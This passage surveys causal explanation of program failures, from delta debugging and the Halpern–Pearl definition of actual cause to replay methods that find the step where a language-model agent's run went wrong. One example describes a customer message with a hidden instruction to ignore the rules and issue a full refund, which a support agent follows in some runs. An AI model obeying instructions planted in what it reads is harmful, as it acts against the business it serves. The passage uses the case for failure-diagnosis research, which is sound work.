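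Zeller's solution represents the state as a graph that records what each pointer leads to instead of its numerical address. The tool can then add or remove a whole item, such as one entry in a list, and adjust the pointers around it. Sumner and Zhang's *Memory Indexing* later introduced a way to match corresponding memory locations in two runs, which makes it safer to move values between the runs.

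A mixed state that doesn't crash can be more misleading. Sumner and Zhang, in *Comparative Causality*, give the example of a short program that reads `y` and `z`. If `y` is greater than 1 and `z` is less than 6, it sets `y` to 5. Otherwise it adds 1 to `y`. It then prints `y`. Suppose that printing 2 is correct and printing 3 is the failure:

| Run | `y` | `z` | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
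| Passing | 1 | 3 | False | 2 |
| Failing | 2 | 6 | False | 3 |
| Passing, with `y` from the failing run | 2 | 3 | True | 5 |
| Failing, with `y` from the passing run | 1 | 6 | False | 2 |

The condition is false in both original runs, so the different outputs should be due to `y` alone. But copying only `y` into the passing run makes the condition true, and the program prints 5. Delta debugging gets the output 3 only if it copies `z` as well, so it reports both variables. Sumner and Zhang found that behavior that occurred in neither original run affected the search for 11 of 15 real bugs.

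The last row shows that the direction of copying matters. Putting the passing run's `y` into the failing run changes the output from 3 to 2, which is the difference we want to explain. In the contrastive terms used earlier, `y` being 2 rather than 1 caused the program to print 3 rather than 2. If we instead put the passing run's `z` into the failing run, the program prints 5. So `z` is a but-for cause of the 3, but it doesn't explain why the program printed 3 rather than 2.

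Copying in one direction can also miss a cause. In another example, a program sets `x` to 3 if `x` is greater than `y`, and then prints `x`. In the passing run, `x` is 5 and `y` is 3 before this step, so the program prints 3. In the failing run, `x` is 1 and `y` is 6, so it prints 1. Copying the failing run's `x` into the passing run makes it print 1, which suggests that `y` is irrelevant. But copying the passing run's `x` into the failing run makes it print 5 instead of 3, because `y` is still 6 and `x` is not greater than it. Five of the 15 bugs had this problem.

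Sumner and Zhang therefore look for the smallest set of differences that meets two conditions:

- Each difference must be connected to the failure by a chain of steps whose results all differ between the runs. This excludes `z` in the first example, because the condition has the same result in both.
- Copying the set must work in both directions. It must make the passing run fail in the original way and make the failing run produce the passing run's result. This brings in `y` in the second example.

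They also restrict the mixed run to paths and uses of data that occurred in at least one of the original runs. In the first example, this stops the program from setting `y` to 5.

These changes can make explanations up to 100 times smaller than those from earlier techniques, according to Sumner's *Automated Failure Explanation* (2013). However, if someone really changed `y` to 2 in the passing run, the program would print 5. Preventing this helps explain the difference between two particular runs, but the controlled run then no longer shows what the program itself would do.

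### Showing developers a similar input that works

We can avoid mixed states by changing only the input and letting the program run normally from the start. *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) does this with a tool called Holmes. Holmes starts with one failing test and produces many slightly different inputs, partly by changing characters or numbers at random. It runs them all and shows the developer up to three passing inputs most similar to the failing one. If the input is a string, a passing input can differ from the failing one by at most three single-character edits. The developer also sees which functions each run called and what they returned.

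In one example, a Java library fails to read the base-16 number `0Xfade`. The prefix for base-16 numbers can be written as `0x` or `0X`. Holmes finds that `0xfade` works, and the developer can see that the code checks for `0x` but not `0X`. Delta debugging would have removed characters to find a shorter input that still fails, which is less informative here than replacing one character.

The researchers examined 330 real defects from four Java projects in the Defects4J collection:

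| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Helpful, and fast enough for an ordinary computer | 29 |
| Helpful, but needs a night or more computing power | 47 |
| Finds a similar passing input, but it does not help | 23 |
| Cannot produce a suitable input | 40 |
| The researchers could not tell | 191 |

The researchers conclude that the method applies to 71% of real defects and helps with 77% of those. The 71% is a share of the 139 defects they could judge, and it includes the 23 for which the result was no use. The method helped with 76 defects, which is 55% of those they judged and 23% of all 330. These figures are partly estimates. Where Holmes found nothing, the researchers altered inputs by hand to see what a better tool might find, and they judged the usefulness of the results themselves after looking at the corrected code.

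They also ran an experiment with 37 people, most of them students. Each person worked on six defects, three with Holmes and three without it:

| | With Holmes | Without Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cause correctly | 96 of 112 (86%) | 88 of 110 (80%) |
| Repaired the defect correctly | 80 of 83 (96%) | 80 of 86 (93%) |

The difference in identifying causes is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). If Holmes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in six experiments. Repairs also took longer on average with Holmes for five of the six defects. Still, 20 of the 37 participants rated the similar passing inputs "very useful". The experiment therefore leaves open whether seeing such inputs makes people better at finding causes.

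Holmes also assumes that a small change to the input does not change the correct answer. This is true of `0Xfade` and `0xfade`, which stand for the same number. But suppose a faulty program returns 12 for the input 5, when the test expects 10. If the program returns 10 for the input 4, Holmes will count that as a pass, even if the correct answer for 4 is 8. The developer would then be comparing two wrong results, believing that one was right.

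## Failures that would have happened anyway

Suppose a program has two defects. D1 makes it crash at line 40. D2 would make it crash at line 90, but the program never gets that far. A programmer repairs D1 and reruns the program, which still crashes. If the failure is "the program crashes", D1 fails the but-for test. D2 fails it too, because a program with only D2 repaired still crashes at line 40. A programmer who relied on the test alone would conclude that neither defect caused the crash, and she might undo a correct repair.

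The but-for test fails in cases of preemption, where one cause brings about the effect and thereby stops a backup cause from doing so. It also fails in cases of overdetermination, where two causes operate together and each is enough to bring about the effect. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition of ‘Actual Cause’*, points out that preemption is also a problem for regularity accounts, although Strevens thinks Mackie's version can deal with it.

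### Describing the crash more precisely

The easiest repair is to describe the effect more specifically. The crash at line 40 depends on D1, because without D1 the program crashes at line 90 instead. Programmers make this repair whenever they compare error messages before and after a change, and it is often enough.

It doesn't help when both defects lead to the same visible failure. If D2 would also have crashed the program at line 40, on the next pass through a loop, then only the time of the crash depends on D1. To count D1 as a cause, the programmer would have to treat the crash as a fragile event, tied to its exact time. Lewis rejected this as a general solution because fragile events have too many causes.

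Describing the failure in more detail also changes the question. A user who lost an hour of work may want to know whether she would have lost it anyway, and the coarse but-for test correctly shows that repairing D1 alone would not have saved it.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis's 1973 theory allows for causes that fail the but-for test. One event causes another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second and each event in the chain depends on the one before.

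Suppose a program looks up an exchange rate in its cache and queries a database only if the cache has no entry. Both wrongly store the rate as 0. The program takes the 0 from the cache, divides by it and crashes. Without the cache entry, it would have taken the 0 from the database and crashed anyway. But a chain of but-for dependence still connects the cache entry to the crash. Without the entry, the program would not have received the 0 from the cache, and once it had skipped the database, it would not have crashed without that 0. No such chain connects the database's 0 to the crash.

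The chain exists because the program ruled out the backup before the crash. Lewis calls this early preemption. In late preemption, only the effect itself stops the backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the standard example to Ned Hall. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, or on her rock being halfway there, because Billy's rock was also on its way at every moment before the impact.

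D1 and D2 are a case of late preemption. Say D1 leaves a pointer empty on line 38 and the program crashes when it uses the pointer on line 40. The empty pointer depends on D1, but with a good pointer the program would have gone on to line 90 and crashed there because of D2. The crash therefore does not depend on the empty pointer, and the chain of dependence from D1 to the crash is incomplete.

Allowing chains also means counting some events as causes that few people would accept. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Similarly, a damaged network packet would be a cause of a successful file transfer if the damage led the program to send the packet again. Lewis accepted such results and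 thought they seem wrong only because boulders generally stop hikers.

Lewis made two further attempts to handle late preemption. In 1986 he proposed comparing the original case with one that has no backup. If Suzy had thrown alone, her rock would have flown and hit in the same way, and the shattering would have depended on her throw. Lewis therefore says that the shattering "quasi-depends" on her throw in the original case. A programmer can apply the idea by repairing D2 first. The program still crashes at line 40 in the same way, but repairing D1 now stops the crash.

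This method goes wrong if the backup process also runs to its end. Suppose a configuration file and a command-line option both set a program's timeout to 0, which makes every request fail. The program reads both but uses the option whenever there is one, a case philosophers call trumping. If the option is removed, the failure depends on the file, which the program reads in the same way with or without the option. The method could therefore count the file as a cause of the original failure, although the program ignored its value.

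Lewis's 2000 theory handles the timeout better. It counts one event as a cause of another if changing whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second does. Changing the option from 0 to 5 seconds stops the failures, while the same change to the file makes no difference. But the theory brings back the problem with fragile events, since it counts anything that delays a crash as a cause of it.

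### The lawyers' test for redundant causes

When each of two defendants would have done the harm without the other, courts cannot let both go free on that ground. The legal scholar Richard Wright therefore developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work on actual causation in law. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that courts increasingly accept the test once they know about it.

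As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) states the test, A caused B if some set of events that occurred, including A, is sufficient for B but is not sufficient without A. The test resembles Mackie's INUS condition and works well for overdetermination. If lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, each is the only member of a sufficient set, and that set is no longer sufficient without it, so both are causes.

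Preemption is harder. D1, together with an input that leads the program to line 40, is sufficient for a crash, but D2 also seems sufficient, together with an input that would lead the program to line 90. Wright discusses a similar case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. He says the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Likewise, D2 would be a cause only if the program had still been running at line 90, but it had already crashed.

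Halpern objects that the extra condition is unnecessary for sufficiency. Once Pamela has drunk the poisoned tea, she either dies of the poison or is dead before it can take effect, so the poison and the drinking are sufficient for her death on their own. The same reasoning applies to D2, since a program that does not reach line 90 has already crashed. Wright needs a stricter notion of sufficiency that follows how the effect came about, and Halpern thinks that defining it requires a formal model. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already given such a definition and stated conditions under which it agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition.

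### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl published their definition of an actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. All three start from a model made of variables and equations. For the two defects, let C1 be a crash at line 40, C2 a crash at line 90 and F any crash. A variable is 1 if the defect is present or the event happens, and 0 otherwise. The equations are:

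C1 = D1

C2 = D2 and not C1

F = C1 or C2

The "not C1" in the second equation represents the preemption, because the program can crash at line 90 only if it did not crash at line 40. Halpern uses equations of the same form for Suzy and Billy. To find what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with the new value and solve the others as before.

In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an effect φ if it meets three conditions:

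1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and some different value x′, such that φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values w.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can stand for one variable or several. In symbols, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where M is the model, u describes the circumstances outside it, and ¬φ means that φ does not occur. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause. The new part is the permission to hold other facts fixed.

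Both defects are present, so D1 and D2 are both 1 in the actual run:

| Change to the model | C1 | C2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove D1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove D1 and hold C2 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove D2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove D2 and hold C1 at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows that D1 is an actual cause of the crash. The program did not in fact crash at line 90, and if we hold that fixed, the crash depends on D1. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the crash depend on D2, because the program crashes at line 40 as long as D1 is present.

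A programmer can do the test in the third row by repairing D1 and stopping the program just before line 90. If the program gets there without crashing, D1 was an actual cause.

The definition also sensibly implies that the damage to the packet did not cause the transfer to succeed. Without the damage, the transfer succeeds whether or not we hold the second sending fixed.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow us to give other variables values they did not have. Halpern illustrates the problem this caused with the example of a prisoner who dies because C shoots him. A had loaded a gun for B, but B did not fire. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version added a condition to exclude such cases. The 2015 version doesn't need that condition, because it does not let us suppose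 that B fired.

### Two checks that reject the same input

Suppose a program runs two checks on each input and rejects the input if either check objects. Both checks are faulty, and both object to a valid input. In C, the line could be:

```
if (check1(x) | check2(x)) reject(x);
```

The program rejects the input if either check objects, and here both did. If we remove one objection, the program still rejects the input because of the other, so neither is a but-for cause. Holding facts fixed doesn't help this time, because the other check did object. If we remove both objections, the program accepts the input. By the 2015 version, the two objections together are therefore an actual cause of the rejection, and each is only part of that cause. By the older versions, each objection is a cause by itself, because we may suppose that the other check had not objected.

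If the programmer writes `||` instead of `|`, C skips the second check whenever the first one rejects the input. The program still rejects the same inputs, provided that the checks only return an answer, but this is now preemption, and only the first check's rejection is an actual cause. The two programs also give the same results as each other if she repairs either check or both, so she needs a record of which checks ran to tell them apart.

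Two defects can also be harmful only in combination. Suppose a search function wrongly reports that a record does not exist, and the code that calls it crashes when there is no record. Fixing either defect prevents the crash, so F = D1 and D2, and both pass the but-for test.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number to these verdicts. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

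1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the effect depended on this cause. An event that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. In an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote for the winner mattered, so each of the eleven voters has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six has a responsibility of 1. The measure relies on the older versions of the definition, by which each of the eleven votes is a cause. Here is how the three programs compare:

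| Situation | Repair only one defect | But-for causes | Actual causes (2015) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 crashes the program before it reaches D2 | Still fails | Neither | D1 | 1 for D1, 0 for D2 |
| Both faulty checks run and object | Still fails | Neither | Both together | 1/2 each |
| The crash requires both defects | Works | Each | Each | 1 each |

Halpern admits that the formula is naive, since it counts how many variables must change but ignores how important each one is. The formula also measures only how close the effect was to depending on the cause, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1. Shapley values, from game theory, are a different way to divide an outcome among its contributors.

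Contributions of different sizes show how much the versions of the definition can disagree. Halpern uses two companies that pollute a river, but the arithmetic is the same for two memory leaks of 100 and 60 megabytes:

| Total leak that crashes the program | Without the 100 MB leak | Without the 60 MB leak | Actual causes (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MB | No crash | No crash | Each leak |
| 80 MB | No crash | Crash | The 100 MB leak |
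| 50 MB | Crash | Crash | Both leaks together |

In the middle row, whether the older versions also count the smaller leak as a cause depends on what other sizes the larger leak could have had. If it could have been 50 megabytes, the program would have needed the smaller leak to reach 80, so the smaller leak is a cause. If it could only have been 0 or 100, there is no such case, and the smaller leak is not a cause.

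### Which facts may be held fixed

Holding C2 at 0 while removing D1 describes a strange run in which the program reaches line 90 with D2 still there but does not crash. Disagreements about the definition are mostly about when such combinations should be allowed.

A company might test its servers with a tool that cuts the network connection only on servers that have code to restore it. On one server, the tool cuts the connection, the code restores it, and a job finishes normally. If we hold the cut fixed and remove the code, the job fails, so the code is a cause of the job's finishing under all three versions. Yet without the code, the tool would not have cut the connection, and the job would have finished anyway. Halpern discusses an example with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there.

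Halpern agrees that the verdict is unreasonable in such cases. His remedy, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, is to ignore any combination less normal than what actually happened. A cut connection on a server without the code would break the tool's own rules, so we can't use it.

This remedy could also undo the verdict on D1, because it is hardly normal for a program to run a crashing line without crashing. Halpern notices the same problem with Suzy and Billy, where the test requires Billy's accurate throw to miss. Under the older definition, we can suppose that Billy did not throw, which makes Suzy's throw a cause with a responsibility of 1/2. The 2015 version does not allow this, because Billy did throw. Anyone who combines the 2015 version with the normality rule must therefore argue that line 90 running without a crash is normal enough to consider.

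It is also unclear whether "normal" means what usually happens, what the specification requires or what is morally right, and these can conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer doubt that the definition needs such a rule. They blame the odd verdicts on models that leave out important steps or include possibilities that nobody takes seriously.

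But there is also no agreed way to choose a model. If we drop C1 and C2 from the crash example and write only F = D1 or D2, the model has the same form as the one for the two checks, and D1 is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest using models in which the causes stay the same when we add more variables. This rules out the short model, but nobody can try every possible addition.

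Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, object to letting the causes found depend on how someone writes the model. Their example is a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp can be described as on if at least two switches agree, or as on if at least one of the three positions is unused. The descriptions are equivalent because three switches leave a position unused exactly when at least two agree.

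Suppose A is at 1 and B and C are at −1. Under the first description, A's position is not an actual cause of the lamp's being on, since B and C agree wherever A is. The second description needs a variable for each position, showing whether that position is unused. Position 0 is unused, which is why the lamp is on, and position 1 is in use. If we hold fixed that position 1 is in use and move A to 0, no position counts as unused and the lamp goes off, so A's position is a cause under this description.

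Gössler and colleagues conclude that equivalent models should have the same causes, and that researchers should start from such requirements instead of adjusting definitions to fit one example after another. Halpern replies that an extra variable represents part of the mechanism, so the two models describe different lamps. The programs with `|` and `||` support this reply. They accept and reject the same inputs, but one never runs the second check, and a definition that ignored this difference could not distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Gössler and colleagues' objection is stronger when the extra variable is only a way of writing the formula and corresponds to nothing in the machine. In a program, we can at least require that each variable stand for something a debugger could observe and change.

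The definition also assumes that the equations determine what happens. For a program that fails in only some runs, we can treat the recorded thread order as part of the circumstances. Fenton-Glynn extends the definition to equations that give only probabilities, for cases where no such record could determine the outcome.

### How hard it is to find actual causes

The but-for test for one candidate takes one rerun if the program behaves the same way every time it gets the same input. Testing for an actual cause can take many more reruns, because we may have to try different sets of facts to hold fixed. With 30 other yes-or-no variables, there are about a billion sets.

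Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete. The answer is easy to confirm once someone has found the right set, but no known method always finds that set in time that grows only as a power of the model's size. For a cause made up of several events, we must also show that no smaller group of them would do, which puts the problem in a somewhat harder class, D^P. The older versions of the definition are harder still in general.

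These results apply to the worst case, but a programmer who has a particular backup in mind needs to try only one or two sets. Researchers have also used SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, to find actual causes in models with only yes-or-no variables.

### Uses in checking systems and investigating failures

A model checker tests whether a model of a system can violate a requirement. If the model can, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that contains the violation. Long counterexamples are hard to read. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes how Ilan Beer and colleagues used actual causes to mark the important parts.

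Their method treats each value in each state as a candidate. The value is a cause if, perhaps after some other values have been flipped, the requirement is still violated but flipping this value as well would satisfy it. Suppose the requirement is that a grant follows every request in the next state:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes | No |
| Grant | No | No |

The request in state 1 and the missing grant in state 2 are causes, because changing either one would make the sequence satisfy the requirement. The missing grant in state 1 is not a cause, because flipping it never affects whether the requirement is satisfied, whichever other values are flipped.

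This analysis flips values in the sequence as if they were independent, without running the system again, so the altered sequence may be one the system could never produce. The result helps someone read the counterexample, but repairing the system requires finding out why it did not send the grant.

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) starts from a log of what several programs did. In its example, a user wants to log in to a server and asks three notaries whether the server's encryption key is genuine. The user's program waits for all three answers and follows the majority. An attacker sends a false key, all three notaries wrongly confirm it, and the attacker gets the password and breaks into the account.

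The analysis first finds a minimal opening part of the log that is enough to reproduce the break-in when the programs interact in a sufficiently similar order. This removes unrelated messages that other users sent afterwards. It then removes the content of actions that only let a program continue. The user's program would have waited forever without a third answer, but after two false confirmations, the content of that answer didn't matter. There are therefore three separate causes, each with a different pair of notaries. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each notary's false answer has a responsibility of 1/2, because it would have mattered only if one other notary had answered correctly.

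Datta and colleagues distinguish causing a failure from breaking the rules because they want to hold people accountable. In their example from the film *Flight*, a pilot breaks the rules by flying drunk but does not cause the plane's dive, which happens because the maintenance staff did not replace a worn part. In the notary example, the user followed the rules, but sending the password was still part of the cause. Their formal language has no branches or loops, so applying the method to ordinary programs would take further work.

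Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use fault trees to work out how a system could fail. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use them to explain failures that have already happened. They illustrate the method with a lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. Members of the public can watch an underwater camera and ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish, and the operator can watch the camera too. The lock stays closed if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to notice the fish:

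lock fails = electricity fails or (public fails and operator fails)

Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not. Under the 2001 version, the public's failure is an actual cause if the model contains only these four variables. If we add a variable for "nobody raises the alarm", the public's failure is no longer a cause, although the lock still fails in the same situations. Under the 2015 version, only the electricity's failure is a cause in both models.

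Caltais and colleagues prove that, for the basic events in a fault tree, an actual cause under the 2015 version is a group of failures that occurred, whose absence would have prevented the system's failure, and from which nothing can be dropped. If the electricity, the public and the operator all fail, the lock does not open, and there are two such groups, the electricity with the public and the electricity with the operator. Checking a proposed group is quick, because it takes one calculation without the whole group and one more for each member.

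However, ordinary fault trees cannot represent preemption. They combine failures only with "and" and "or", so they cannot show that the program can crash at line 90 only if it survived line 40. An investigator who drew a fault tree for D1 and D2 would find only that both defects together caused the crash. She would need the log or the line number of the crash to single out D1.

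## Finding the step that made a language-model agent fail

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses each action, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and other programs carry it out. Because no code fixes the order of the actions, an agent that fails after 60 of them may have no faulty line of code. We can still apply the but-for test to the steps of the run. The main difficulty is that the agent may act differently each time it runs.

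### Why the same task leads to different runs

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the usual agent loop. The model receives general instructions and the user's task, and replies with tool calls, which are requests to run specific programs with given inputs. The tools return their results. The model then reads everything so far and either makes more calls or gives a final answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of words. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable next word, identical requests often get different answers. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly, and this can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics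 processor repeating the same multiplication gets exactly the same result each time, so rounding alone does not explain the variation. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the load on the server varies. This changes how many requests the server processes together, and the size of that batch affects the calculation.

Small differences between runs grow because every later choice depends on the text so far. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents on programming tasks. At temperature 0, one agent solved 19.8% of the 500 tasks in its worst round and 25.2% in its best. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then used different strategies.

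Rerunning the whole task is a poor test of a repair, because the outcome can change even when nothing has been repaired. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied teams of agents that worked on web tasks at temperature 0. When they restarted 536 failed runs without changing anything, the same failure came back only 68% of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. Even a rerun that succeeds may not have solved the original problem. In one task, an agent had to find out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but it could not get the weather records. On a rerun it still had no records, guessed 30% from general patterns and happened to be right.

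### Looking for the step in the transcript

The benchmark Who&When tests whether language models can find the step that made an agent fail by reading a record of the run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, they choose the earliest.

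This is a but-for definition, though nobody reran the agents to apply it. Three experts read the records of 184 failures from 127 systems and named the agent and step responsible. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the answers. The best methods, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, named the same agent as the experts in 53.5% of cases and the same step in 14.2%. Random guesses would have matched the agent in about 21% of cases and the step in about 12%. Later methods score higher.

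The definition also has a weakness, since it requires correcting all later actions along with the mistake. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive even if it did no harm, because the later corrections alone would make the run succeed.

High scores on such labels can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, matched 67% to 96% of the labels in the sets they examined. Many of these agents had given up, and by convention the label goes to the point where they did. The researchers also searched 596 failed customer-service runs for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 runs. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the last-step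 rule did little better than chance.

### Redrawing one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool that tests the steps by experiment. It works as follows:

1. Record everything the model saw, each action it chose, each tool result and the outcome.
2. Pick a step, keep all earlier actions as they were, and let the same model choose the action at that step again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
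4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original bad outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

The tool can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. Redrawing is the basic test because it changes only the random outcome.

In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent would decide on a refund in 40% of runs, and that the other steps never vary in any way that matters:

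| Step redrawn | Steps the agent chooses again | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 1 to 4 | 40% |
| 2. Decide to refund | 2 to 4 | 40% |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 3 and 4 | 100% |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 4 | 100% |

Redrawing step 1, where the agent looks up the order, helps as much as redrawing the decision only because the agent then makes the decision again. Redrawing any harmless step before the decision would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the size of the effect which step caused the failure.

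Shah chooses the last step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that is step 2, the last point where choosing again could prevent the refund. This avoids blaming the refund call, which only carried out the decision.

However, the answer can depend on how many times the programmer repeats the test. If the agent would back out at step 3 in 2% of runs, 20 continuations would probably not show it, but several thousand would, and the rule would then choose step 3.

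Redrawing also finds only steps where the agent might have acted differently. If the agent misreads the refund policy every time, redrawing that step has no effect, even though a correct reading would have prevented the failure. To test such a step, someone has to supply a different action.

### Dividing a failure between two steps

The last-step rule is unsuitable when a failure needs two bad steps. Suppose an agent misreads an amount and then skips the check that would have caught the mistake. When redrawn, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and the run fails only if both go wrong.

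| Steps kept as they were | Steps redrawn | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | 1 |
| Misread amount | Check | 0.3 |
| Skipped check | Amount | 0.3 |
| Neither | Both | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

If the agent starts again from the step where it reads the amount, it also redraws the check, and the probability of failure falls by 0.91. Redrawing only the check lowers it by 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing everything lowers the probability by only 0.91. The last-step rule would select the skipped check and leave out the misread amount, even though the run would not have failed without the misreading.

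Shah therefore also uses Shapley values to divide the total effect between the steps. We start with both steps redrawn, put the original steps back one at a time, and average what each step adds over all possible orders. For the misread amount:

- If we put it back first, the probability of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3, which is 0.21.
- If we put it back second, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1, which is 0.7.

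Its Shapley value is (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455. The skipped check has the same value, and the two add up to 0.91, the total effect of redrawing both. Shah ran the tool on an artificial model with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the run, and 20 steps already allow more than a million combinations. Shah's tool tries a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. Steps in a real run can also depend on one another, unlike those in the artificial model. If an agent redraws an early step and looks up a different customer, putting back its original next action may make no sense.

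In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) criticise Shah for testing the tool only on two artificial models and for not reporting how often its replays match the original actions. These tests show that the arithmetic works when the steps have a known structure, but not how well the tool explains the failures of real agents.

### Replacing one action and subtracting a placebo

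Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score how well language models diagnose failed runs. An agent works in a simulated back office of an online shop, where it has to do things like calculate compensation for late deliveries. Another model, the diagnoser, reads the complete run and learns that it failed, but not why. It must name one step and one replacement action. The test then goes as follows:

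1. The software repeats the agent's recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every tool result is identical to the original.
2. It carries out the replacement action and shows the agent the result.
3. The same agent continues by itself, five times.
4. As a placebo, the software returns to the same point, carries out the agent's original action and again lets the agent continue five times.

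The score is the share of runs that succeed with the replacement minus the share that succeed with the placebo, which is the original action. If four of five runs succeed with the replacement and one of five with the placebo, the score is +60 percentage points. The diagnoser can't pass advice to the agent, because the software discards free-text explanations and shortens other text.

The first step guards against incomplete restoration. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always behaved like one another, but in 20 of the 24 cases they behaved differently from the original run, because the saved state lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026)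 describe a similar problem with 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs passed all their replay checks, and 68 passed when Liu and Lu reset the random-number sequence before each interaction.

Canale and Soulis wanted failures that the agent would not avoid by trying again. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the task. They then went back to the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund, repeated it, and let the agent continue from there in five separate runs. If more than one of these runs succeeded, they dropped the failure. This left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps.

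The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The models also did not all run at their highest reasoning setting. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose to +47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer.

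Always naming the last step does much worse here than it does against labels. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last step but could still choose the replacement action. The lower score is well above zero because some runs lacked only one action at the end.

One case shows how much depends on the exact choice. An agent calculated a customer's compensation correctly over 44 steps, but its email to the customer was missing required content or had gone wrong in some other way. The diagnosers proposed these repairs:

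| Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a certain order | 3 of 5 for two models | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

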